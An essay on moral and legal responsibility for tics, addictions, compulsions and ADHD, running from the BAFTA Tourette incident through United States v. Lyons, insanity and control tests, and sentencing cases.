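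Lyndsay Hay, a committee member at Tourette Scotland, thought nobody should have apologised on air. "Would you apologise for someone that couldn't walk?" she asked, in remarks that The Tab also quotes. Her comparison is weak, because a guest who cannot walk hurts nobody by it, and Randall's cart is a closer match. But Hay has a better argument, which is that people usually take a public apology to mean somebody did wrong. When a host apologises for a guest's tics, the audience may conclude that the guest should have stopped himself or stayed at home. Most people with Tourette's already live in fear of saying something inappropriate, according to Hay, and a public apology for their tics would confirm that fear.

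Randall and Hay disagree less if we ask what each apology is for. BAFTA could properly apologise for what it had arranged badly, but not for Davidson's having Tourette syndrome. The next day, BAFTA (2026) came close to apologising for its arrangements. It apologised to Jordan and Lindo without reservation, stated that tics do not reflect a person's beliefs, and took responsibility for putting its guests in a very difficult situation. Davidson tried to apologise too. Dawn's *Tourette’s activist John Davidson explains involuntary outburst at BAFTAs, apologises to presenters* (2026) reports that he contacted the studio behind *Sinners* to speak directly to both actors and to the film's production designer, Hannah Beachler. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term *agent-regret* for what a lorry driver feels when, through no fault of his own, he runs over a child. A bystander would be sorry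 too, but we would think it odd if the driver felt no more than that. Davidson's wish to apologise makes sense in the same way, and nobody should read it as a confession.

The BBC is in a different position, since no tic caused the broadcast. Randall wrote in February that the producers had chosen to leave the word in. The complaints unit later found that they had missed it, so that part of her argument fails as she put it. A weaker version still holds, because a broadcaster that knows what to listen for can be careless without choosing to air the word. Davidson also had a grievance against the BBC, which had let millions of people hear the worst moment of his evening. LBC (2026) reports his complaint that it had not contacted him directly.

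BAFTA also commissioned an independent review from RISE Associates, and in April BAFTA (2026) published its conclusions. The reviewers found no malicious intent and did not think the evidence showed institutional racism. But they found that BAFTA had not fully understood the risk of a live appearance, that staff had not passed on early warning signs, and that nobody was clearly in command after the slur was shouted. BAFTA's trustees accepted these findings and apologised to the Black community and to disabled people, including people with Tourette syndrome, who had been judged unfairly because of the incident.

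By the autumn *I Swear* had seven nominations for the BAFTA Scotland awards, which took place in Glasgow on 15 November. The organisers announced that Davidson would attend the ceremony but follow it by video link from a separate relaxed space inside the venue (McDonald, 2026, *BAFTA Creates Relaxed Space for John Davidson at Scotland Awards*). He had suggested this himself (Wilkinson, 2026, *I Swear leads charge for Scottish BAFTAs*), and family and friends were to join him. The film won three awards, including best feature (Creamer, 2026, *I Swear leads Bafta Scotland Awards*). A precaution like this implies no blame for February, but it burdens the disabled guest, and it would look much worse if BAFTA had imposed it on him.

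### How involuntary a tic is

Cumming told the audience that a person with Tourette syndrome has no control over his language, and BAFTA used nearly the same words the next day. This was a fair short way to tell people not to blame Davidson, but the clinical research on control in Tourette syndrome is less clear-cut.

Most people with tics feel a *premonitory urge*, an uncomfortable bodily sensation, such as pressure, tension or an itch, that builds up before a tic and fades after it. Wohlgemuth and Watson (2025), in *Premonitory urge in tic disorders*, reviewed 155 studies of such urges. In an early one by Cohen and Leckman (1992), nearly 80 per cent of participants had them, and nearly 60 per cent found the urges more distressing than the tics. Leckman and his colleagues then questioned 135 patients aged 8 to 71, and 92 per cent described their tics as wholly or partly a voluntary response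 to the urge. Researchers sometimes call tics "semi-voluntary" for this reason, as *Sense of agency and its disturbances* does.

Many people can also hold a tic back for a while, though tension builds as they do. When Woods and Himle (2004) told four children with Tourette syndrome to suppress their tics, the number of tics fell by about 10 per cent. When the children earned tokens for periods without a tic, it fell by about 76 per cent. Such experiments usually have between 4 and 15 participants, so the exact figures mean little, and some people suppress tics far better than others. But the tokens plainly gave the children a reason to hold back, and they responded to it. TIC Lab's *Do social contexts impact tic expression?* (2025), a summary by a research group at the University of Minnesota, explains that tics also vary from place to place, probably because the brain learns from how other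 people have reacted to them.

The figures don't show that Davidson could have stayed quiet, because they describe tics in general. People notice an urge less often before quick, simple tics, and many children notice no urges. On average, patients become aware of their urges about three years after the tics begin, so an urge cannot be the whole cause of every tic. Hay says that people with offensive tics don't realise what they have said until they have said it. When patients call a tic "voluntary", they may mean only that they gave in to it, as someone gives in to a sneeze. Excitement and anxiety also make tics worse, and Davidson was at a televised ceremony that might honour the film of his life.

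How long a person must suppress his tics matters most, because suppression is like holding one's breath, which a person can do for a minute but not for a whole awards ceremony. Suppression gives him some control over when he tics but much less over whether he does, so a separate room to tic in can help where an instruction to keep quiet would not.

### Schroeder on tics that feel chosen

In 2005, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued that his colleagues had excused people with Tourette syndrome for the wrong reason, because they thought of a tic as something like a knee jerk. Many people with the syndrome experience a tic as freely chosen, and they can respond to reasons for and against it. For example, someone may hold a tic in during a job interview and let it out in the corridor. On most accounts of responsibility, a person is responsible for an act if they chose it and would have held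 back for a good enough reason. Schroeder still thought it wrong to treat a shouted tic as morally equivalent to the same word shouted by anyone else.

Schroeder looked for the explanation in the nature of desire. He argued that an urge can move someone to act without being anything that he wants. We blame people largely for what their acts reveal about what they want. According to the standard theory, to want something is to be motivated to bring it about, so a man who feels a strong urge to shout a slur, and shouts it, wanted to shout it, and his act reveals an ugly desire. Schroeder rejected the theory because he rejected that conclusion. He thought neurology supported him, because Tourette syndrome involves faults in the brain systems that select and start movements, and these faults could push a person into action without help from the reward system, on which he believed desire depends.

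We can keep the standard theory and still excuse the tic. Perhaps the man wants relief from the tension and has no wish to insult anyone. Wanting relief is innocent, and when resisting hurts enough, we forgive people for giving in. This account seems simpler to me, but it makes the excuse weaker if the urge was mild and he could easily have resisted it for ten more seconds. On Schroeder's account, the strength of the urge matters less, because even a weak urge reveals nothing about what he wants, though we might still blame him for not caring enough to wait.

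### When people expect someone to hold back

*When Do People Have an Obligation Not to Tic?*, by Masotti and Conway, published in full in 2024, reports two experiments on how ordinary people judge cases of this kind. Participants read about a man with Tourette syndrome who felt an urge to tic and then did. The setting was either formal or informal, which changed how far he seemed obliged to hold back. The urge was either weak or strong, which changed how far he seemed able to. Participants then rated how much he was to blame, how much free will he had and how good a person he was.

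Participants blamed the imaginary man more when he seemed more able to hold back his tic and, to a lesser extent, when he seemed more obliged to. Their ratings of his free will depended mainly on his ability. Ratings of his character hardly changed, though they were highest when he had little obligation and little ability to refrain. Women, younger people and people who knew someone with Tourette's judged him more kindly. Davidson's harshest critics judged his character by his tic. The results suggest that people can think someone should have held a tic in without thinking him a bad man, though reading about an imaginary man is very different from hearing a slur across a concert hall.

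The results also help to explain why charities insist that tics are uncontrollable, since people who believe this blame less. But Masotti and Conway warn that the same belief makes people with Tourette's seem to have less free will, as though they were malfunctioning machines. *I'm not being rude, I'd want somebody normal*, a focus-group study whose title quotes a participant, found that teenagers did not blame peers with Tourette's, because the illness forces them, but then described them as trapped inside bodies they could not govern. The teenagers started by excusing a tic and came close to exempting the person from responsibility altogether. In a survey of 221 people, those who read a biological explanation of Tourette behaviour blamed it less than those who read a psychological one, but they wanted just as much distance from the person.

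Masotti and Conway would rather make tics seem normal, so that people with Tourette's feel little duty to suppress them and nobody has to deny that they have some control. This is good advice for a bark or a jerking arm, but I doubt that it can work for a racial slur, because the people the slur demeans would have to get used to hearing it.

### Tics in court

If English prosecutors had charged Davidson under section 5 of the Public Order Act 1986, which covers abusive words within the hearing of someone they are likely to distress, they would have had to prove that he meant his words to be abusive or was aware that they might be. He knows the word is abusive, so that requirement might not protect him. His obvious answer would be that a tic is not voluntary conduct. But English courts have held that partial control defeats a plea of automatism, and a prosecutor could cite the 92 per cent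 of patients who called their tics at least partly voluntary. The Act also provides a defence of reasonable conduct, which a court might prefer if it wanted to acquit without deciding how voluntary a tic is.

The insanity defence fits Davidson's case badly. A tic has an internal cause, so an English court might well treat his plea as one of insanity. But the M'Naghten rules would not help him, because people with Tourette syndrome ordinarily know what they are doing and that it is wrong. Vicario (2023) found their moral reasoning intact and suggested that they have difficulty suppressing inappropriate behaviour or an altered sense of being its author. A control test would fit that problem much better, if a court accepted a neurological condition as a mental disease or defect.

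A diagnosis of Tourette syndrome does not show that a particular act was a tic. Vicario cites a cohort study in which people with Tourette syndrome or another chronic tic disorder were more likely than others both to commit violence and to suffer it. About nine in ten patients have another psychiatric condition, most often OCD or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which may better explain some of the violence. Tics are brief and repetitive, so they would not explain why a defendant followed someone home and then hit him.

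Tics also come up in civil cases, where a person can lose without being blamed. In *Ray v. Kroger Co.* (2003), a supermarket clerk in Georgia sued for disability discrimination after Kroger dismissed him for tics that included racial slurs and obscenities, which customers could hear. The federal court ruled for Kroger because, even though he couldn't help what he said, he could not do a job that brought him into contact with customers.

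## Addiction, compulsion and United States v. Lyons

Someone with Tourette syndrome may be able to hold back a tic for a minute but not for an evening. People with an addiction or a compulsion can be in a similar position, but they are holding back a deliberate act, such as buying a drug or washing their hands for the tenth time. They know what they are doing and usually have some reason for it, so their excuse, if they have one, is that they could not stop. Most American federal courts recognised that excuse in principle until 1984, the year of United States v. Lyons, in which a man addicted to painkillers tried to use it.

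### Lyons and the Hinckley acquittal

Robert Lyons began to suffer from several painful illnesses in 1978. His doctors prescribed narcotics to take as needed, and he became addicted. Federal prosecutors in Louisiana later charged him with twelve counts of obtaining controlled drugs by fraud. Lyons pleaded insanity, arguing that addiction had left him without the capacity to obey the law. Under the Model Penal Code test that the court then used, this incapacity would excuse him even if he knew that the fraud was wrong. He offered medical experts who would testify that the drugs had damaged his brain. He had also lost more than forty pounds, and his bones had become so brittle that he broke three ribs and three vertebrae during a convulsion.

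The trial judge refused to admit any of this evidence. In the first appeal decision in *United States v. Lyons* (1983), a Fifth Circuit panel reluctantly held that the jury should have heard it, because an earlier decision of the same court seemed to require that result. The full court then agreed to rehear the case.

By then John Hinckley's acquittal had made the insanity defence very unpopular. He had shot Reagan and three other people in 1981, hoping to impress the actress Jodie Foster. At his trial in 1982, the expert witnesses disagreed mostly about whether he was psychotic. The judge told the jury to acquit unless the prosecution had proved him sane beyond reasonable doubt. After the verdict, both the American Psychiatric Association and the American Bar Association recommended abolishing control tests. Hinckley's case was an odd reason to do so, since whether he was psychotic bears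 at least as much on what he understood as on what he could control.

In *United States v. Lyons* (1984), Judge Gee wrote for seven of the thirteen judges, who held that addiction alone is not a mental disease for legal purposes, even if it began with a doctor's prescription. The majority would treat psychosis or physical brain damage caused by drugs differently. Gee argued that an addict who breaks the law to get drugs still makes a reasoned choice, because he could have entered treatment instead. He repeated an earlier court's remark that nobody is excused "simply because he wanted to very, very badly." He also thought it strange to excuse addicts from other crimes when Congress had set severe penalties for merely possessing drugs.

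Five of the six dissenting judges agreed that addiction alone was not enough. They added that it did not matter whether an addict had started by choice, since his incapacity is the same either way. That is right about capacity, but it leaves out prior fault. On that question, Lyons could say that he had only followed his doctors' orders. Hammill (2021), in *After the Opioid Epidemic*, suggests that people might be more sympathetic to him today, having seen how much harm overprescribing did. Courts have been more cautious. In 2018 the highest court in Massachusetts held that a judge could order a woman with an opioid addiction to stay free of drugs as a condition of probation. It declined to decide, on the evidence before it, whether addiction had left her unable to comply.

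### Why the majority dropped the control test

The ruling on addiction would have defeated most of Lyons's defence, but the majority also abolished the control test for all defendants. Gee relied heavily on the law professor Richard Bonnie, who had argued that there is no objective basis for distinguishing an impulse an offender could not resist from one he merely did not resist. The American Psychiatric Association had compared this distinction to the one between twilight and dusk.

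Gee also feared that defendants would fake a loss of control and that psychiatrists' opinions about it would confuse jurors. Prosecutors had to disprove such claims beyond reasonable doubt, which he thought nearly impossible. He argued that the self-control test was unnecessary for most psychotic defendants, because those who could not control themselves would usually also meet the cognitive test for insanity. Until science could measure self-control, he wrote, the law should "treat all criminal impulses—including those not resisted—as resistible". He ordered a new trial so that Lyons could try to show that brain damage had kept him from appreciating that his conduct was wrong.

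Congress made the same change for all federal courts six months later, in the Insanity Defense Reform Act. According to the Department of Justice's *Insanity—Present Statutory Test*, the Act requires that a severe mental disease or defect left the defendant "unable to appreciate the nature and quality or the wrongfulness of his acts". The Act also required the defendant to prove his insanity. That requirement alone would have dealt with Gee's worry about the burden on prosecutors, without abolishing the control test.

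All six dissenting judges objected that this was the wrong case or the wrong time for such a change. Neither side had asked for it at first, and the government began to argue for it only after the judges' questions showed their interest.

Judge Rubin dissented on the substance in *United States of America v. Robert Lyons* (1984). He argued that when a state punishes someone for conduct he could not avoid, it punishes him without fault. The majority accepted this principle for people who could not understand that they were doing wrong, and Rubin saw no moral reason not to extend it to people who could not control themselves. Punishing them also would not deter others with the same illness, who by definition could not obey the law.

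Rubin also complained that the majority had no evidence that the old test worked badly. People in Wyoming had guessed that between 13 and 57 per cent of criminal defendants pleaded insanity. The true figure was about one in 200, and only one of the 102 pleas succeeded. With so few successful pleas, it is hard to believe that many guilty people were escaping through the control test, though the figures don't show whether juries decided control cases correctly.

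### Whether the cognitive test is any easier

Bonnie's objection has two parts, one about drawing a line and one about measurement. The first is that resisting an impulse can be slightly hard, very hard or impossible, with no natural point at which an excuse should begin. The same is true of understanding. A psychotic man may grasp that killing is illegal, half believe that his victim is a demon, and feel some unease about what he is doing. A jury must still decide whether he appreciated that it was wrong, so the lack of a sharp line is no reason to keep the understanding test and drop the control test.

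The complaint about measurement is harder to answer. Rubin replied that jurors always have to infer states of mind, such as what a defendant intended, how a threat affected him or whether he knew he was doing wrong. The legal scholar and forensic psychologist Stephen Morse thinks this argument proves too much. In *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (Morse, 2023), he argues that psychologists have valid tests of cognitive abilities but no test of self-control that isn't circular. A central item in one expert's published test was whether, in the clinician's judgment, the person could control himself.

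Morse is right that psychologists measure reasoning better than they measure self-control. But a reasoning test given in hospital months after a killing does not show whether the killer appreciated that it was wrong when he did it. Jurors have to judge that from what he said and did at the time. They can judge his self-control from the same kind of evidence, such as whether he waited for a better opportunity, whether he had tried to get help, and what he had already lost by giving in.

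The best figures on the overlap between the two tests come from Maryland, which has kept both. Donohue, Arya and colleagues reviewed the reports on 416 defendants whom evaluators at state hospitals judged not criminally responsible between 2002 and 2005. The evaluators found that 361 lacked both understanding and control, 44 lacked only control, and 11 lacked only understanding. Gee was therefore right that most people who meet one test also meet the other. But if overlap were a reason to abolish one of them, fewer of these defendants would lose the defense if Maryland abolished the cognitive test.

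These were evaluators' opinions, not verdicts, and some reports barely explained how the evaluator reached them. Evaluators also cited delusions most often as the main reason for finding a lack of control alone, in 18 of the 44 cases. Donohue and colleagues give the example of a man who believes his neighbour's satellite dish is injuring him. He knows that smashing it is wrong but thinks he has no alternative. He is doing what would seem sensible if his belief were true, so it is not obvious that his self-control has failed, and a broader cognitive test might excuse him.

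### The policeman at the elbow

To test whether an impulse was irresistible, lawyers and psychiatrists have long asked whether the defendant would have done the same thing with a policeman standing beside him. If he would have waited for the policeman to leave, he could presumably have resisted. Evaluators used a hypothetical question of this sort in only one of the 44 Maryland cases that depended on control alone, and they discussed whether the defendant could have delayed the act in only five.

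The test gives some evidence of whether a person can delay an act, but much less of whether he can abstain from it. Lyons would surely not have presented a fraudulent prescription in front of a policeman. He would have come back the next day or gone to another pharmacy. If a person can postpone an act, it is probably not like a seizure, but he may still be unable to postpone it indefinitely. The test also depends on a guess about what the defendant would have done in an imaginary situation, often based on his own account.

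Kleptomania shows how strict the test is. People with kleptomania repeatedly steal things that they do not need and could often afford. They feel mounting tension beforehand and pleasure or relief when they steal, and many are ashamed afterwards. According to the standard American diagnostic manual, they generally avoid stealing when they are likely to be arrested at once, for instance in view of a police officer. A typical person with kleptomania would therefore fail the policeman test, however much she had tried to stop stealing. In 2009 Grant, Kim and Odlaug reported a small trial in which naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids, reduced stealing and the urge to steal more than a placebo did. This makes kleptomania look more like an addiction than like OCD, in which people usually perform rituals to relieve fear.

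Courts have shown little sympathy for such disorders. Donohue and colleagues suggest this is because they consist of repeated illegal or dangerous acts, from which society mainly wants protection. There is also an argument from prior fault. A woman who knows that she steals in department stores can plan, when she feels no urge, to stay out of them or take someone with her.

Judges can also limit the control test without abolishing it. Rubin pointed to *United States v. Torniero*, in which a man charged with carrying stolen jewellery across state lines blamed compulsive gambling. The appeals court held that a compulsion to gamble did not by itself bear on whether he could stop himself from transporting stolen goods. A defendant also had to show that respected experts regarded his condition as a disease that could have impaired his control over the offence. Lyons's case would have met the relevance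 requirement, since he was addicted to the kind of drugs he obtained by fraud.

Occasionally a real threat tests self-control in the way the imaginary policeman is meant to. *The Brain-Disordered Defendant* (Redding, 2006) describes a 40-year-old schoolteacher who suddenly began soliciting prostitutes and making sexual advances to his stepdaughter. A court ordered him to complete a treatment programme or go to prison, and he failed the programme because he kept asking other participants for sex. Doctors then found a large tumour pressing on the frontal lobe of his brain, and the behaviour stopped when surgeons removed it. His failure to stop under a direct threat of prison is better evidence that he had unusual difficulty controlling himself than the tumour alone, which would show only what caused his behaviour, since every act has some cause in the brain.

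### What incentives show about addiction

Researchers have tested more directly whether people with addictions can abstain when they have a good reason to. In 1994 the psychologist Stephen Higgins and his colleagues reported a trial with 40 people who were dependent on cocaine. All of them received counselling, and half could also earn vouchers for goods by giving cocaine-free urine samples. Those who could earn vouchers went without cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6 weeks for the others. Doctors whose careers depend on staying off drugs also do fairly well. A 2008 study followed 647 American doctors who had gone back to work under supervision after treatment for addiction, and 19 per cent tested positive for alcohol or drugs over five years. These doctors had advantages that many people with addictions lack, and the figure excludes those who had failed earlier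 in the programme.

Morse adds that drug use falls when prices rise and that most addicts quit without professional help. He concludes that people with strong urges are still acting for reasons, unlike someone having a convulsion. The evidence supports him on this, since nobody could put off a convulsion to earn a voucher. But an average does not show that a particular person could have abstained, and people who respond to vouchers might not abstain without them. Morse accepts that a fair test would be based on what we can expect of people in ordinary circumstances, not on what they would do with a gun to their heads.

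The vouchers may also help explain why the threat of prison so often fails. Prison is far worse than missing a voucher, but it is distant and uncertain, whereas the voucher comes soon after each clean sample. Perhaps people with addictions have particular trouble giving weight to distant consequences. If so, Lyons's disregard of the criminal law doesn't show that nothing could have changed his behavior.

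Even a single act of restraint can be hard to interpret. In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Leroy Powell, an alcoholic, for being drunk in public. Powell testified that he had taken only one drink on the morning of his trial, and agreed with the prosecutor that he had stopped because he had to be in court. His own lawyer then asked whether he had stopped because he had no money for another. Powell answered that someone had given him the drink and that he could not have bought more.

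### Compulsions in OCD

Philosophers have often used a compulsive hand-washer as an example of someone who cannot help what he does. Smith (2022), in *The Moral Psychology of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, objects that such characters are usually caricatures. One of them, invented by the philosopher Michael McKenna, washes his hands whenever he hears the word "germ" and would do so even if he had to breathe poisonous gas to reach the sink. McKenna's example leaves out what the man thinks about any of this. People with the disorder describe more deliberate behavior. A man who fears infection from dogs, for example, may wash repeatedly after meeting one because he is trying to prevent an illness and calm himself.

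The patients whom Smith quotes at length mostly check things rather than wash, but their accounts show the same pattern. One woman turns a light switch on and off for ten or fifteen minutes because she fears that a half-closed switch might start a fire. She says she can't make herself stop, although she knows the fear makes no sense. Another patient, Dr S, was driving to a final examination when he began to fear that he had hit someone without noticing. He turned back and searched the roadside for a body, left to sit the examination, and then returned to search again.

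Dr S had a reason for searching and could put off the search when something else mattered enough. His compulsion was still alien to him, or ego-dystonic, in that he did not want to spend his day looking for imaginary victims and was embarrassed when a police officer saw him. Smith concludes that most people with OCD can respond to reasons. He argues that they go wrong by finding too many reasons or by giving remote dangers far too much weight.

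Anna's treatment for her fear of harming her baby, called *exposure and response prevention*, also depends on patients being able to resist their compulsions. In 2005 the psychologist Edna Foa and her colleagues reported a trial with 122 adults, in which 62 per cent of those who started this treatment responded, compared with 8 per cent of those who took a placebo. This is good evidence that many patients can learn to resist, but weaker evidence that they could have resisted alone before treatment, because they start with easier tasks and have a therapist's help. Smith also accepts that some of the most severely ill, who may be housebound and spend many hours a day on rituals, might need medication or other treatment before they can attempt exposure and response prevention.

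Rituals such as handwashing rarely lead to criminal charges, but they help with Lyons's case because they show the difference between being able to delay acting on an urge and being able to get rid of it. The phrase "irresistible impulse" blurs that difference. Dr S chose when to search and planned how to do it, but he could not easily stop caring about the body that was not there. An addict may likewise be able to wait until the pharmacy opens and still find it extremely hard to go without the drug for a month.

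### Morse and Brink

The philosopher David Brink defends a separate control requirement in *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility* (2021). On his view, a responsible person must be able to recognise reasons and to act on his judgment about them despite temptation and distraction. Brink thinks irresistible urges, paralysing phobias, severe depression and some brain injuries can take away the second ability while leaving the first largely intact. He would keep the control part of the Model Penal Code test.

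Morse tries to show that each of Brink's examples is a failure of rationality. Someone with a severe phobia misjudges danger, and someone with severe depression has a distorted view of his own worth and abilities. People with frontal brain injuries act impulsively because they cannot attend to the consequences. Morse explains craving similarly, arguing that at its peak an addict may be unable to think about anything except the drug.

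Some other people seem unable to stop because they face a terrible choice. Morse excuses a person who commits a crime under a serious threat, even though his mind is working normally, because we cannot fairly expect him to resist. An addict might compare withdrawal to such a threat. But the criminal defence of duress ordinarily requires a threat from another person, and withdrawal is rarely as bad as the death or serious injury usually threatened in duress cases.

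On Morse's account, even an addict overwhelmed by craving is usually still to blame, because in calmer periods he can see what is likely to happen and has a duty to take steps to prevent it. This is an argument from prior fault, and how well it applies to Lyons depends on facts his trial never explored. Prosecutors charged him with twelve separate frauds, so he probably had calm periods in which he could have looked for treatment. But a man with a painful illness may have reason to doubt that he can manage without the drug, and he may have nobody to help him stop.

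Much of the disagreement is about what to call the impairment. The woman at the light switch knows that her fear makes no sense, but she cannot give that knowledge its proper weight. Morse would call this a cognitive problem, while Brink could say that her judgment is sound but she cannot act on it. Under the 1984 federal test, a court would ask only whether she appreciated the nature and wrongfulness of her act, so someone in her state of mind who committed a crime would be guilty on either description.

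This is a difficulty for Morse, who says that a law without a control test will cause little or no injustice. That could be true only if the cognitive test were broad enough to include people who know that an act is wrong but cannot keep the consequences in mind. Morse favours broad cognitive tests, and criticises the narrow one under which a Texas jury first convicted Andrea Yates, who had drowned her five children believing she was saving them from hell. But the *Lyons* majority and Congress abolished the control test without widening the cognitive test. Redding argues that this leaves people with frontal brain damage without an excuse, because they usually know right from wrong but have trouble acting on that knowledge.

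Morse has no objection in principle to a control test, despite the title of his earlier article, "Against Control Tests for Criminal Responsibility". He thinks that nobody has yet explained what a pure failure of control would be or how to measure one, and that the law should adopt a control test if somebody does both.

### Holding addicts responsible without blaming them

Both men ask when an addict deserves blame. The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who has also worked as a therapist, thinks we can often hold someone responsible without blaming him. She accepts the evidence that most people with addictions keep some control over their drug use. She also thinks telling them they have none is harmful, because they need to use that control to recover. A therapist can therefore tell a patient that he chose to use drugs last night, ask him why, and hold him to an agreed consequence without anger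 or contempt.

Pickard asks people to give up hostile blame even when it might be deserved, so she is not offering an excuse in the usual sense, which would make blame undeserved. Her reasons are partly practical, since blame tends to drive patients away from treatment. She also points out that many addicts use drugs to relieve pain or misery and have few better options. In 2013 she and the legal scholar Nicola Lacey argued that criminal courts could adopt the same attitude by convicting offenders and giving them proportionate sentences that aim at rehabilitation.

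Such a court might have convicted Lyons and sent him for treatment, which would probably have suited his case better than an insanity verdict or a long prison sentence. But a therapist usually has not been harmed by what the patient did, and it is much harder to expect this attitude from someone whose house an addict has burgled. A criminal conviction also condemns the offender publicly, however kindly the judge speaks to him.

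### Where the law still asks about control

In England, the defence of diminished responsibility has covered failures of self-control since *R v Byrne* (1960). Byrne had strangled a young woman and mutilated her body. Doctors testified that he had violent sexual desires that he found difficult or impossible to control. The trial judge told the jury, in effect, that this could not amount to diminished responsibility, and the jury convicted Byrne of murder. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, held that an abnormality of mind could include an inability to control one's acts by willpower.

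Lord Parker accepted that science could not prove the difference between a man who did not resist an impulse and one who could not, an objection that later persuaded the majority in *Lyons*. He still concluded that jurors should approach the question "in a broad, common-sense way". Parliament kept self-control in the defence when it rewrote the law in 2009, so English courts have been deciding such questions for more than sixty years. But a mistake is less serious in England than it would have been in *Lyons*, because the defendant must prove the defence and, if he succeeds, is still guilty of manslaughter and can be imprisoned for life, as Byrne was.

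English judges have also had to consider addiction under the same defence. In *R v Tandy* (1989) an alcoholic woman had strangled her daughter after drinking most of a bottle of vodka. The Court of Appeal held that she could rely on her alcoholism only if drinking had injured her brain or she had been unable to resist the first drink of the day. In *R v Wood* (2008) the court relaxed this approach, and a defendant no longer had to show that every drink was involuntary. The judges had come to accept that an alcoholic can have partial control over his drinking, which suits a defence that only mitigates.

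American law also relies on impaired control, but mainly to confine people. Kansas can keep a sexual offender locked up for treatment after he has served his sentence if a mental abnormality makes him likely to offend again. Michael Crane had exposed himself to a woman in a tanning salon, then gone to a video shop, waited until he was the only customer and attacked the clerk. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002) the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the state had to prove he had "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", but not that he lacked control completely. Justice Breyer reasoned that this proof was needed to distinguish such offenders from ordinary dangerous criminals, whom the state should deal with through punishment.

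Justice Scalia, in dissent, asked how a judge could explain this to a jury, and imagined one telling jurors to decide whether Crane was 42 per cent unable to control himself. Morse admires the dissent, and his own position is consistent, since he distrusts judgments about control whether they help or harm the defendant.

Kansas's combination of rules is harder to defend. A defendant who says he could not control himself has no insanity defence at trial, but when his sentence ends, the state can use the same difficulty as part of its case for confining him indefinitely. Congress created a similar combination when it removed loss of control from the federal insanity test in 1984 and then, in 2006, allowed the government to confine sexual offenders who would have "serious difficulty" in refraining from further offences.

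The two rules do serve different purposes, since punishment depends on what someone deserves for a past act and this kind of confinement depends on what he is likely to do next. A person can also have serious difficulty controlling himself and still be responsible, just as a poor driver is responsible for driving too fast. A legislature could therefore decide that only a complete loss of control should excuse, but that a partial loss is enough to justify confinement.

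But the federal test Congress enacted does not excuse even a complete loss of control. Gee also refused to excuse it, mainly because he thought nobody could reliably identify one. If he was right, nobody can reliably identify serious difficulty in controlling oneself at a commitment hearing either, where Kansas must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Gee had called that burden all but impossible for prosecutors who had to show that a defendant was in control. A state that believes its experts when they say a man cannot easily stop himself should let a jury hear the same evidence before convicting him, or at least let a judge consider it before sentencing him.

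## Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in court

Judges sometimes consider impaired control at sentencing, and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is one of the conditions defence lawyers raise. Doctors diagnose it in people who have been unusually inattentive, restless or impulsive since childhood, in more than one part of their lives, and whose schooling, work or relationships suffer as a result. About 5 per cent of children and 2.5 per cent of adults have it. ADHD rarely causes a complete loss of control. People with ADHD struggle more than most with things everyone sometimes finds hard, such as listening to the end of an instruction, so a court has to decide how much allowance to make for a difference of degree.

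### What ADHD impairs

People with ADHD have trouble staying focused on dull tasks and holding back a first response, so they may interrupt a question to answer it or buy something the moment they want it. They also easily lose track of a goal while doing something else, as when a man goes upstairs for his keys and starts tidying a drawer instead.

One common test, the Conners Continuous Performance Task, measures attention and inhibition. A person watches letters appear on a screen and presses a key for every letter except X. If he fails to press the key for another letter, his attention has probably drifted. If he presses it for an X, he has failed to hold back a response that has become automatic.

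Experts can disagree about what a defendant's Conners scores mean. *Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Freckelton, 2024), a review of court decisions from several countries, describes a Canadian schoolboy who committed two armed robberies in one night, wearing a mask and carrying a knife. A psychologist thought his scores reflected significant problems with attention and impulsivity, but a psychiatrist thought the same scores meant he might be "no more than high normal". The judge decided that the boy had robbed people "for kicks", and that ADHD might partly explain this but did not reduce his responsibility.

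The psychologist Russell Barkley describes ADHD as a disorder of self-control in which future consequences have too little influence on what a person does now. He concludes that ADHD is an explanation, not an excuse, and that other people should make the consequences more immediate instead of removing them. The vouchers that helped people stay off cocaine worked in much the same way. But Barkley also thinks people with ADHD should be spared moral indignation, because the difficulty is not their fault. Withholding indignation already means blaming them less, so his view is closer to mitigation than it sounds.

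### Why ADHD usually comes up at sentencing

Defendants with ADHD seldom meet a cognitive test of insanity, because someone who snatches a phone on impulse usually knows that he is stealing it. He has a better chance under a control test, but the Model Penal Code requires that he lack *substantial* capacity to obey the law, and most people with ADHD obey it most of the time. An automatism defence is even less promising, because he directs his own movements. Freckelton mentions diminished responsibility as a possible partial defence in jurisdictions that recognise it.

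A defendant can also use ADHD to deny that he had the necessary state of mind. In *Gill v The Queen* (2020), a New Zealander who had run from the police wanted a psychiatrist to testify that people with ADHD act impulsively and often take in only part of what they hear. He hoped to use this evidence to dispute that he had run because he realised he was being arrested. The trial judge excluded the evidence at trial, though he thought it would be useful at sentencing, and the Court of Appeal agreed that it was inadmissible at trial. The psychiatrist had never met Gill and accepted that ADHD varies a good deal between people, and his most recent medical record was nearly two years old when he ran.

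At sentencing, a judge can give some weight to a partial impairment. The judge can also consider whether prison would be especially hard for the offender and whether treatment would make reoffending less likely. The last two considerations can shorten a sentence without reducing the offender's blame, so it is difficult to tell from the sentence alone how far the judge thought ADHD excused the offender.

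### Matheson's thefts and Versteeg's assault

In *R v Matheson* (2001), a lawyer in Nova Scotia pleaded guilty to five counts of dishonesty after stealing C$117,000 from clients. Dr Ahmed, a physician who had treated him, testified that he had ADHD. She described marked inattention, impulsive decisions and a failure to see how events would affect him. She added that clever adults with the disorder enjoy novelty and thrills but get bored with desk work. She asked the court not to send him to prison, because he needed medication and someone to keep reminding him of his tasks and their long-term importance, and she thought he could get both only at home.

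Justice MacAdam had to weigh this against Matheson's betrayal of his clients' trust. He sentenced Matheson to two years less a day, to be served in the community, and ordered him to repay money and accept supervision. Freckelton thinks the evidence persuaded the court that ADHD had significantly influenced the offences. But Ahmed's evidence would explain a neglected file better than a theft, and the five counts suggest that Matheson had time to reconsider. Ahmed's treatment plan may have influenced the sentence as much as any reduction in blame did. In 2012 an Ontario judge cited *Matheson* when sentencing another offender with ADHD, but still sent that offender to a penitentiary.

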